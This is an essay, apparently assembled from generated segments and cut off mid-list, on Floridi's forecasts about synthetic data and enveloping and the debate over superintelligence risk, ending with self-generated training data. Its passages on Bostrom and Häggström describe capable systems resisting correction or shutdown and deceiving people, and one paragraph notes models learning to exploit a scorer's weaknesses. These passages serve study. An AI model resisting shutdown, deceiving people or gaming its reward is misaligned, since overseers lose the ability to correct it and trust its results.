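# Floridi's "What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be" and his case against the superintelligence framing

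## What Floridi forecast in 2019, and on what reasoning

*What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* is a fifteen-page editor's letter that the philosopher Luciano Floridi published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in March 2019. He predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) systems would increasingly learn from data they generate themselves, and that people would increasingly rebuild their surroundings to suit the limited abilities of machines.

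Floridi works on the philosophy of information and the ethics of digital technology. Dartmouth's *Luciano Floridi*, a biographical page for his spring 2025 stay there, lists him as editor in chief of that journal, founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center, and a professor at the University of Bologna. He held a chair at Oxford when he wrote the essay.

Floridi also criticizes the idea that AI is heading for superintelligence, meaning a system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but he makes that case elsewhere. The 2019 essay never mentions superintelligence by name, and only one passage comes close to discussing it. On the first page, Floridi says some people will keep selling catastrophic forecasts, set far enough ahead that "the Jeremiahs will not be around to be proven wrong". He calls such forecasts untestable and compares their appeal to that of zombie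 films. He aims to say where AI is likely to go, at some risk of later embarrassment.

### A definition of AI by its results

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth summer workshop that founded the field. They defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human ...". Floridi accepts this definition and reads it as a counterfactual, meaning that if a person did what the machine does, we would call the person's behaviour intelligent. It does not follow that the machine is intelligent, and he thinks inferring that it is "smacks of superstition". A dishwasher may clean plates better than its owner, but it cleans them differently and needs no intelligence to do so. He likewise treats the Turing test as a check on whether a machine's results are indistinguishable from a person's.

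Floridi defines AI by outcomes, as "a reservoir of smart agency on tap". By agency he means the capacity to interact with an environment, act with some autonomy and, often, learn. People can use that capacity for tasks that would otherwise take human intelligence. He argues that AI solves problems by performing tasks successfully without needing to be intelligent, and that an AI solution is possible in principle wherever a task can be done this way. His example is the app on his phone that beats him at chess.

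The usual name for this thesis comes from a later editorial, Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), which applies it to ChatGPT and other large language models. He writes that these systems "do not think, reason or understand" but process the form of texts statistically, getting results that people get by grasping meaning. He still calls them agents because they can learn to improve the difference they make to the world, whereas a sea wave makes a difference but cannot learn to improve it.

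Floridi had already drawn the distinction behind this thesis in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011), where he separated two projects that share the name AI. One is a branch of engineering that reproduces the results of intelligent behaviour, and he judged it astoundingly successful. The other is a branch of cognitive science that tries to produce intelligence itself, and he called it "a dismal disappointment". When IBM's Watson beat its human opponents at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he concluded only that artefacts can be smart without being intelligent.

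Other philosophers dispute both halves of the phrase "agency without intelligence". Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, denies that language models lack intelligence and also questions whether they are agents. She would reserve the word "agent" for systems that act autonomously and that things can be "up to". Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in the conclusion of *Transforming Agency*, discuss the dangers of thinking in terms of agency without intelligence. The 2019 forecast can withstand much of this criticism because it needs only the weaker claim that a machine can succeed at many tasks without the understanding a person would bring to them, as the chess app does at chess.

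### From recorded data to data made from rules

The data half of the forecast starts from a shift already under way in 2019, from large data sets to good ones. Floridi contrasts two medical systems. Researchers from San Diego trained one on 101.6 million data points from 1,362,559 visits by children to a medical centre in Guangzhou. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained the other with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and it matched or exceeded experts at referring patients with retinal disease after training on only 14,884 scans. Floridi reasons that if the quality of data matters that much, so does its origin, and he arranges the possible origins on a scale according to the kind of rule that produces each.

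| Kind of data | Rules that produce it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Recording rules: someone observes a system and writes down what it does | Eye scans from a hospital |
| Anonymised | Abstracting rules: someone masks or removes detail from historical data | Patient records without names |
| Hybrid | Mostly constraining rules, with historical data to learn from | Artificial faces modelled on photographs |
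| Synthetic | Constitutive rules | Chess games that a program plays against itself |

Floridi warns that rules and data do not match one to one. He also warns about the word "synthetic", which people have used since the 1990s for anonymised historical data. He reserves it for data that an AI system has generated entirely by itself, without recorded examples. A looser definition would make his forecast much easier to fulfil.

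His example of hybrid data is the generative adversarial network, a 2014 design that sets two neural networks against each other. The generator produces an image, such as a face, and the discriminator, which has access to real photographs, accepts or rejects it. Each rejection gives the generator a little information about what real photographs look like, and it adjusts. Although the generator never sees a photograph, its faces come to resemble those in the photographs. The faces are new rather than blurred copies, but the method could not work without the photographs.

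Floridi expects developers to want fully synthetic data because such data are clean, already in the right format for the system that made them, and easy to regenerate if lost. They also infringe nobody's privacy while the system is in development, though privacy problems may return once people use it. He adds that the system has a "maker's knowledge" of the data, meaning that it knows how they work because it made them.

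Whether a developer can have data like these depends on whether the rules are constitutive, as in chess, or constraining, as in football. There are no chess moves before the rules, and the rules generate all the legal moves and no others, so a program that has them can explore any possible game. People kicked balls about before football had rules, and the rules only put limits on this. They do not determine what a player can do with a ball, so no program could derive real football matches from the rulebook. Floridi grants that AI can still play virtual football or analyse a rival team from recorded matches.

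From this he draws the essay's central claim. If people can turn a process into a game and give that game constitutive rules, then AI will be able to generate its own fully synthetic data and become the best player on the planet. He defines a game as a formal interaction in which players compete under rules towards a goal. He calls turning a process into a game "ludification", since "gamification" already has another meaning.

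### AlphaZero

The conditional generalises from one system. DeepMind's AlphaZero learnt chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go from their rules alone, whereas IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had made use of a database of grandmaster games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the method. For any position *s*, a neural network with adjustable parameters θ gives two outputs: **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of the final result. A search procedure then plays out many continuations, preferring moves that look promising and that it has seldom tried, and returns a revised set of probabilities, **π**. The program uses **π** to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then supply the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a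 draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term falls as the network predicts results more accurately. The second falls as the network's choice of moves gets closer to the one the search reached with more computation. The third, weighted by a constant *c*, discourages large parameters. The improved network then plays the next games, which supply better training data. This cycle starts from random play and uses no human games.

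Floridi notes that AlphaZero played 44 million training games in 9 hours, while a 2018 database of games from the whole history of chess held about 6.3 million. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind repurposed its AlphaGo AI* confirms the first figure, and ChessBase's *Opening Encyclopedia 2018* (2018) confirms the second. AlphaZero therefore played seven times as many games as the human record contains, at roughly 1,360 games a second. The comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because its earliest games were random shuffling. But after training it was strong enough to win 155 games and lose six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero*.

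AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training also depended on hardware and scoring, which Floridi's essay gives little attention. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games, so the nine hours measure elapsed time, not the amount of computation. Floridi stresses that the rules of chess determine the legal moves, but they also determine who won, and without that result (*z*) AlphaZero could not have told good play from bad. His definition of a game does require a goal. Even so, a process could have exact rules but no exact test of success, and a machine could then produce endless data without getting better at anything people care about.

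### Where the rules are unknown

Floridi takes brain tumours as his limiting case. Tumours presumably develop according to some rules, but people didn't make those rules, so scientists have to work them out from observation. So far they have only general principles and theories, and he thinks they may never have more. So nobody can turn tumours into a game like chess and have a program generate cases as good as real ones. He cites a 1945 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, which says that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. Similarly, the best training data are either the historical data themselves or data generated by the same rules that produced them. Without those rules for tumours, we need data from real cases.

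Floridi does not conclude that AI will do badly in medicine, where a system that learns from brain scans can still outperform experts and find patterns they missed. His forecast gives a sufficient condition for superhuman performance, not a necessary one, so an AI system that surpassed every specialist by studying hospital records would not refute it. A counterexample would be a process with known constitutive rules and a clear goal at which self-generated data failed to produce the best player.

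Beyond his conditional forecast, Floridi more loosely expects researchers to push hard for data that are "as-synthetic-as-possible", which he thinks are likely to be one of AI's "holy grails". He also expects researchers to take more interest in the gaming industry, which probably has the best expertise in ludification. He would welcome mathematical proofs that some kinds of process can never become games of this sort, because they would show the limits of AlphaZero's approach.

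### Difficult problems, complex problems and enveloping

The second half of the essay is about AI in the physical world, including robots. Floridi classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Complexity is the amount of computation a problem takes, in steps and memory, and computer science has exact ways to measure it. Difficulty is the amount of skill it takes. For this he draws on research into human motor development, which separates gross skills such as jumping from fine ones such as typing. He puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and plots four household tasks on the two scales.

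| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Switching on a light | Tying shoelaces |
| Complex | Washing dishes | Ironing shirts |

Chess, like washing dishes, is easy but very complex, while football, like tying shoelaces, is simple but difficult. Machines handle complexity very well but difficulty badly. Floridi therefore draws an arrow across the map from simple but difficult tasks to complex but easy ones, and predicts that successful AI will follow it as developers translate difficult tasks into complex ones. He acknowledges in a footnote that others made this point before him.

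The difficulty scale is the weak part of the argument. Floridi admits that it rests on stipulation, and he applies it inconsistently. He lists washing the dishes among the tasks that need fine motor skills, then marks it as easy because "even a philosopher like me can do it". He marks chess as easy because anyone can learn the rules in a few minutes, which doesn't show that playing well is easy. Without an independent measure, "difficult" can come to mean "what machines cannot yet do", which would make the claim that machines struggle with difficult tasks true by definition.

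The translation itself is clearer, because he describes how people carry it out. They change the environment until the machine's limited abilities suffice, which Floridi calls enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space within which a robot can work. A dishwasher's envelope is a waterproof box in which spraying water is enough to clean the dishes, so engineers don't need to build an android that washes them at the sink. Amazon does the same on a larger scale with warehouses designed around robotic shelves. Enveloping may require far more computation, but machines can handle that. "Difficulty is the enemy of machines, complexity is their friend", he writes. Enveloping is limited by ingenuity, cost and what customers will accept. He applies the idea to driverless cars, self-lacing shoes and ironing machines, and in each case expects a redesigned setting to work better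 than a robot that imitates a person.

He also says that the more sophisticated a machine's capacities are, the less enveloping it needs. Progress in AI could therefore undermine this half of the forecast more easily than the half about data. A more capable system would be less dependent on a specially prepared road, but it could make just as much use of self-generated games.

Floridi's prediction extends a trend he had been describing for eight years. In the 2011 editorial he wrote that people had been enveloping the world for decades without fully realising it, and he reused several of the editorial's sentences almost unchanged in 2019. He also insisted in the editorial that the trend had nothing to do with "some sci-fi singularity", meaning speculation about a super AI taking over. He returned to the subject in a 2013 keynote, *Enveloping the World*, and in his book *The Fourth Revolution*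 (2014), which he cites for the concept in the 2019 essay.

Floridi is also more worried in the earlier texts. In *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper from November 2013, Floridi (2015) compares people and AI to a married couple. AI is the hard-working, stupid and inflexible spouse, and people are the clever, adaptable and lazy one. The marriage works only because the clever spouse gives way. As a trivial example, he describes a family that builds round walls and buys furniture with longer legs to suit its robot vacuum cleaner.

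### Later versions, and what can be tested

Floridi reissued the argument in several forms. A chapter with the same title came out in 2020 in the yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab, his research group at Oxford. A version dated 7 April 2020, *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2020), opens with a "divorce between agency and intelligence" and lists five developments: a shift from logic to statistics, the adaptation of the environment to AI, the translation of difficult problems into complex ones, the tension between regulative rules (his new term for constraining rules) and constitutive ones, and the push for synthetic data. The divorce then became the thesis of the first part of his book, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The book's chapter on the future adds a section on generative models such as ChatGPT.

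The 2019 essay contains these claims that later events can bear out or contradict:

- Wherever they can, developers will move away from purely historical data towards hybrid and preferably synthetic data.
- If people can turn a process into a game with constitutive rules, AI will generate its own data for it and become the best player.
- Where nobody knows the rules, as with brain tumours, AI will go on needing historical or hybrid data.
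- AI researchers will turn increasingly to the gaming industry for its skill at designing games.
- Driverless cars will become a commodity once people can envelop the environment around them. An airport shuttle is a plausible early case and a village school bus an unlikely one.
- Machines for housework will look like boxes and not like androids.

Floridi's forecast of a general shift towards synthetic data is hard to disprove because he predicts it only "whenever possible". His claims about cars and housework are bolder, since a car that could handle unprepared country roads in snow, or an android that sold widely because it could iron, would count against them.

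Floridi gives no date or probability for his forecasts, apart from the words "near future" in the title. This is awkward because the essay opens by mocking prophets who cannot be proven wrong, and a forecast without a deadline cannot be proven wrong either. His defence is that the real value of foresight lies in anticipating ethical, legal and social problems early enough to act on them. He thinks it would be "quite sterile" to predict which seeds will grow and then do nothing to help the good ones. In his view, the past shapes the future without fixing it, so people can still design and govern what comes. That is a fair reason to make a forecast, but anyone who plans to act on it, for instance by rebuilding roads, would also want to know roughly how long they have.

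## The dispute over whether superintelligence is a distraction

Floridi wrote about superintelligence before his 2019 forecast, in several short polemics that share jokes, examples and whole paragraphs. The first, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, appeared in an American Philosophical Association newsletter in spring 2015. His *Financial Times* column *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* followed in January 2016, and his essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* appeared in the magazine *Aeon* later that year. The fullest version, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, came out in 2022.

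### Floridi's case

In all of these except the newspaper column, Floridi divides the debate between two "churches". Singularitarians believe that artificial superintelligence is coming, that it may dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. AItheists believe that computers only manipulate symbols, that this can never amount to thinking, and that there is therefore nothing to worry about. Floridi rejects both and places good philosophy in "the boring middle". In his view, machines succeed without being intelligent, and they are already changing work, politics and people's idea of themselves.

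Floridi's middle position is much closer to that of the AItheists. He admits that he agrees with much of what the philosopher John Searle, his example of an AItheist, says. In the *Financial Times* column he makes an argument that an AItheist could also make: chess and quiz programs are versions of the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of computation, and such a machine lacks "the intelligence even of a mouse". Unlike the AItheists, Floridi calls true AI "utterly implausible" rather than impossible, and he thinks that digital technology matters a great deal anyway.

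Much of Floridi's case against the Singularitarians is that a superintelligence being logically possible is no reason to believe in one. Bertrand Russell made the same point about a tiny china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, which nobody can disprove. Floridi is equally unimpressed by the warning that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, because they would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He would change his mind if someone pointed to something in present or foreseeable computer science that made superintelligence even remotely plausible.

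Singularitarians appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi answers with a joke from *The Economist*. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and has since grown to over 30 pounds. If that growth continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Real growth often follows a sigmoid curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Moore's law also measures computing power, not intelligence.

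Floridi argues that machine intelligence is zero, like that of an abacus, and rejects the claim that it is low but rising, because adding zeros to zero still gives zero. He also borrows an image that he credits to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in which climbing a tree is the end of a journey rather than the first step towards the moon.

Finally, Floridi thinks that worrying about superintelligence is harmful. He calls it "irresponsibly distracting" and a preoccupation of rich societies, and contrasts it with the lack of safely managed drinking water, which affected 2.2 billion people in 2019. He puns on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to argue that the danger comes instead from H.A.L., or "humanity at large", meaning people who misuse technology.

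In September 2026 Floridi told ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian researchers in North America, that he had not changed his mind. He thinks enthusiasts, who promise a panacea, and catastrophists, who warn of an existential risk, "work as allies" because both assume that AI is intelligent and will one day overtake people. In November he told Italpress that the real fears are who controls what, data, and the environmental impact (*IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa”*, 2026).

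### The argument on the other side

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, published the original argument in 1965, and Floridi quotes it at length. In steps, it runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
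4. Repeating this would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the definition. The fourth needs a further assumption, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough for the process to continue, which Good simply asserts with the word "unquestionably". Floridi's sigmoid curve is a fair objection, since returns may diminish. But a curve may level off at any height, and AlphaZero's progress at chess levelled off far above the best human players. The curve for AI in general would be reassuring only if it flattened at or below the human level, and Floridi gives no reason why it should.

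In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side of the debate, argues that human intelligence is probably not the upper limit. Evolution produced it through a crude local search, and he thinks it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible design. If intelligence is a matter of processing information, engineers should be able to match what evolution did, using the brain as a template. This also weakens the comparison with Russell's teapot, because physical systems that think already exist, while nobody has seen anything like the teapot. Their existence doesn't show that anyone will build an artificial one soon. On timing, Häggström has to rely on forecasts, which he says moved from several decades in 2020 to often less than ten years by 2024.

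Floridi bases his own confidence on the claim that nobody knows how to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand so little about the brain. He concludes that the answer is "not now, not never", and compares true AI to a calculation that would outlast the universe. The comparison is too strong, because a computer scientist can work out how long such a calculation would take, while Floridi can point only to the present lack of a method. He also argues that AI succeeded by giving up on copying human intelligence, and if so, our ignorance of the brain shouldn't be much of an obstacle.

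Good's argument is mostly about power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later argued that this power would be dangerous. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind whose cognitive performance is far above that of people "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). Russell, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Both definitions describe what a system can do and don't require it to be conscious or to understand anything in the way a person does.

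The danger comes from the system's objectives, because people are bad at saying exactly what they want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Whatever a system's final goal is, it will help the system to stay in operation, acquire resources and keep that goal unchanged. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. So when people notice that they have specified the wrong objective and try to correct it, a capable system may resist, and one that is much better than they are at planning and persuasion may succeed.

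Häggström adds that such a system would not need robots, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. He also relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. He admits that none of this is as certain as a mathematical theorem, but argues that the case is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

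### Competence without understanding

Floridi anticipated part of the obvious reply. In 2022 he complained that a short BBC film about his ideas had equated "better at accomplishing tasks" with "better at thinking". He wrote that machines do more and more things better than people, but they do so without thinking, and that if someone defines thinking as doing those things, "then we are having a linguistic debate".

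But if the disagreement is linguistic, resolving it can't settle whether the machine is dangerous. Someone who fears superintelligence can stop calling the system intelligent and still fear it. Suppose a system had agency without intelligence, in Floridi's sense, and outperformed people at research, planning, persuasion and nearly everything else. It would meet Bostrom's definition, and Floridi's thesis would give no reason to feel safe around it. The argument about adding zeros fails in the same way. Floridi says his phone beats him at chess without understanding anything about the game, so a complete lack of understanding doesn't limit performance.

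Floridi can still deny that such a system is coming. In 2022 he listed "flexible intelligence" among the things machines lack, and he attributed their success to enveloping. If machines succeed only where people have adapted the environment to them, they won't become competent at nearly everything. This is a better argument than the one about zeros, but it is a forecast about capabilities, and later evidence can count against it. In the *Financial Times* column, his examples of success were chess, *Jeopardy!* and vacuuming. In the ISSNAF interview, he mentions translation, diagnosis, checking legal documents, advanced mathematics and writing sonnets, and insists that machines do all of this "without understanding anything whatsoever". Even if he is right, the range of tasks has moved a long way towards the general competence in Bostrom's definition.

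Floridi's other answer, which he gave to ISSNAF, is that a system that acts without understanding cannot be accountable for what it does, so responsibility stays with the people who designed, bought and deployed it. This is a convincing view about blame, and it matters for law and policy, but it does not make an accident less likely or less severe.

Floridi might also say that machines have no will of their own. He wrote in 2016 that his robot vacuum cleaner will clean the floor increasingly well, "but it will never book a holiday for itself with my credit ...". Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to have a will. AlphaZero has no desire to win, yet it takes the opponent's queen when that improves its chances. Similarly, a system trained to complete long tasks might prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot complete anything once it is off. Experiments would be needed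 to find out how often real systems would behave like this.

Floridi could still reply that humanity at large is the problem, because people chose the objective and deployed the system. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they reconstruct from popular media and call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens human existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or poor foresight, and we have good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, so there is little need to spend significant resources on superintelligence.

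They find two main faults in the argument. First, if carelessly handing research over to AI systems counts as a human failing, then so does the cause of every other technological disaster, which makes the premise true but uninformative. Second, finding out which failings matter most may require studying the very scenarios that, according to the argument, people should neglect. They add that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence, which is not true of most technologies. They accept that reducing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI. The paper does not come from a neutral source, since one of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

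A third popular argument against the doomsday scenario, made by Steven Pinker and others, is that people can simply decline to build the dangerous machine, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can make effective choices before a superintelligence exists. But they doubt that an off switch would help much afterwards, because the system could by definition out-plan and out-persuade the people controlling the switch. Floridi's view that designers and deployers must answer for their systems is most useful in the earlier period, because it supports acting early, which people who fear superintelligence also want.

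In one respect, Floridi's thesis that machines understand nothing even helps those who worry about superintelligence. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that an AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity should also be able to work out that killing people to make more paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that this confuses facts with values, since a system could know everything about human morality and still not care. Floridi cannot share Müller and Cannon's hope, because a machine that understands nothing will not understand that killing people is wrong.

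### Does talk of superintelligence draw attention from present harms?

Calling superintelligence a distraction may mean that it deserves less attention than it gets. How much attention it deserves depends on how likely and how bad the outcome is, which is why Häggström treats the reality of the risk as the core issue. Work on the risk is a distraction only if the risk isn't real, in which case the money should go elsewhere. Floridi therefore can't use distraction as an independent reason to dismiss the risk. His comparison with drinking water is also too broad, because it would count equally against most work on the ethics of AI, including his own.

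"Distraction" may also mean that talk about superintelligence reduces concern about bias, privacy or misinformation. This is an empirical claim, and Häggström points out that the effect could go either way. If the total attention people give to AI's problems is fixed, attention to one problem leaves less for the others. But alarm about extinction might also make people more interested in AI's problems generally, including these. He cites a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose clearly in the months after two open letters about extreme risks. The letters may not have been the cause, because ChatGPT and its successors were drawing attention to AI in general at the time.

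Swoboda and colleagues likewise find little evidence that discussion of existential risk has pushed present harms off the political agenda. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They concede that there are some trade-offs, since removing bias and toxic material from training data, for example, might do nothing about existential risk.

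The most direct test of the distraction claim is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. Participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

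If existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should rate those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
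| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise in Study 1 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The one fall, in Study 2, just missed significance (*P* = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. The existential headlines did make participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in Studies 1 and 3, but participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

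This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make readers stop caring about ordinary harms. It is weaker evidence against Floridi's claim, because he also worries about how journalists, funders and governments spend their time, which a survey taken just after someone reads five headlines can't measure. His own example from government does little to support his claim, though. He told ISSNAF that when he sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, bias, accountability and data governance took up the time, and "nobody needed a rogue superintelligence to fill the agenda". The group began work in 2018, years after Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had issued their warnings, yet by his account it still concentrated on the matters he considers real.

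### The Turing test and the aubergine

Floridi also backed his scepticism with a bet. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said many people in AI believed that a computer would be close to passing the Turing test within five years. In 2015 Floridi promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. No program did. The programs of the time were poor enough to justify his confidence. At the 2015 competition, a judge asked what was too small if a car could not fit in a parking space because "it was too small", and the program that won the consolation prize replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia.

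In 2022 Floridi could still write that no AI had ever passed the Turing test, and that programs kept failing with tricks from the 1960s. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a human persona, and 36% when they had not. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time. With the persona, GPT-4.5 met even the standard Floridi had set out in the *Financial Times*, under which a machine passes if the judge cannot tell the difference 70% of the time.

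Floridi does not owe the aubergine he bet, because the bet had expired. The result also does not refute his view of machine intelligence, because he always treated the test as necessary but not sufficient, like a driving test that a bad driver can pass. But in 2022 he also called it "a way to check whether AI is getting any closer". He had counted years of failure as evidence that true AI was not on the way, so success must be some evidence against that view.

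### Machines that improve machines

Floridi's case against an intelligence explosion relies on the gap between the skills machines have today and the ability to build something better. He asks how a superintelligence could develop from the skills a car needs to park in a tight spot. Yet in the same 2022 article he likens AlphaZero's self-play to "a two-knife system that can sharpen itself", and says that digital technologies improve by using their own output as input. So he accepts that a machine can improve itself in a limited way.

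AlphaZero's learning was limited to adjusting its network's parameters. DeepMind's researchers chose the network, the search procedure and the quantity that training would reduce. Good's explosion requires a machine that can also do the researchers' part. Häggström therefore considers AI research an especially important ability, and thinks progress could become orders of magnitude faster once AI systems match people at it. Parking has little bearing on whether AI can do this research. A better test of Floridi's position is whether AI can invent training methods as good as human researchers' methods, and whether its contributions speed up the next round of progress.

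Research is harder than chess. AlphaZero could play games very fast and got a clear result at the end of each. A researcher with a new training method may have to train a large model to find out whether it works, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. That can take weeks and a great deal of money. This time and expense might slow an intelligence explosion or prevent it, which is a much more specific reason for doubt than the claim that machines have no intelligence.

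## Has AI come to learn from data it makes itself?

Floridi's forecast about data missed the most important development of the next few years, the rise of language models from 2020. His 2019 essay does not discuss them, and he expected a shift towards smaller, better data sets. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and they depended on enormous quantities of human writing, which is historical data in Floridi's terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the language model it released in December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books.

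The forecast was more accurate about the next stage of training. Once a model has learnt from human text, developers often train it further on its own attempts at problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this practice as combining data generation and training in a single loop.

### Training on checked answers

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it needs questions whose answers a program can check. It runs as follows:

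1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards, including the reasoning that led to them, become more likely, and the others less likely.
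5. The adjusted model tries the next questions.

In DeepSeek's version, the comparison in step 3 gives answer *i* an "advantage" of

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In an invented example, a model answers the question "What is 17 × 24?" four times and gets 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the working behind 408 more likely. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the question.

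The model makes its own training data, as AlphaZero did, in the sense that nobody wrote the working it learns from. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its solutions also became longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although the researchers had given it no examples of this.

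People still supplied the questions and the correct answers. DeepSeek's set for this kind of training included 26,000 mathematics problems, along with problems in coding, science and logic. This partly vindicates Floridi's interest in small, good data sets, since tens of thousands of reliable questions achieved a great deal. But they did so only because the model had already been trained on trillions of tokens. Guo and colleagues say that this earlier text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for the later training to select from.

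They left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. They also had trouble with tasks such as writing, where another model usually scores the answers because a program can't check them. With enough training, a model can learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses instead of writing better. For these tasks they used data from human annotators and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

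This pattern is close to Floridi's forecast. He thought AI could generate its own data where a process has constitutive rules, which fix every legal move. DeepSeek instead needed a way to check the result. Its science questions were multiple-choice, and nearly a third of them were about biology. Nobody has constitutive rules for a living cell, but a program can compare a model's choice with an answer key. So a model can learn from its own attempts in more fields than Floridi's condition suggests, although someone has to provide the key.

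Researchers have since looked for checks on tasks that seem less suited to them. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) extends the method to tasks that combine images with tool use. *RLVER* (2025) applies it to empathetic conversation, using rewards based on emotion, which is a bold example of Floridi's ludification. Where no exact check exists, other researchers have used a second language model as the judge or treated the majority answer as correct, according to *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025). Such judges also learnt from people, so their rewards bring historical data back into training.

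### Setting its own problems

If people must write every question, the supply of questions may limit what a model can learn. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this limit by having one model set and solve the problems. The problems all concern short Python programs, so a computer can check them by running the code. Suppose a program reverses a list. The model may have to predict the output from the program and an input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

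The model first proposes a program and an input. Python runs the program twice to make sure that it works and gives the same result each time, and the output becomes the correct answer. The model then tries to solve the problem several times. It earns a reward for each correct solution, and a separate reward for having set a useful problem:

- 0, if it never solves the problem or always does
- 1 minus its success rate, otherwise

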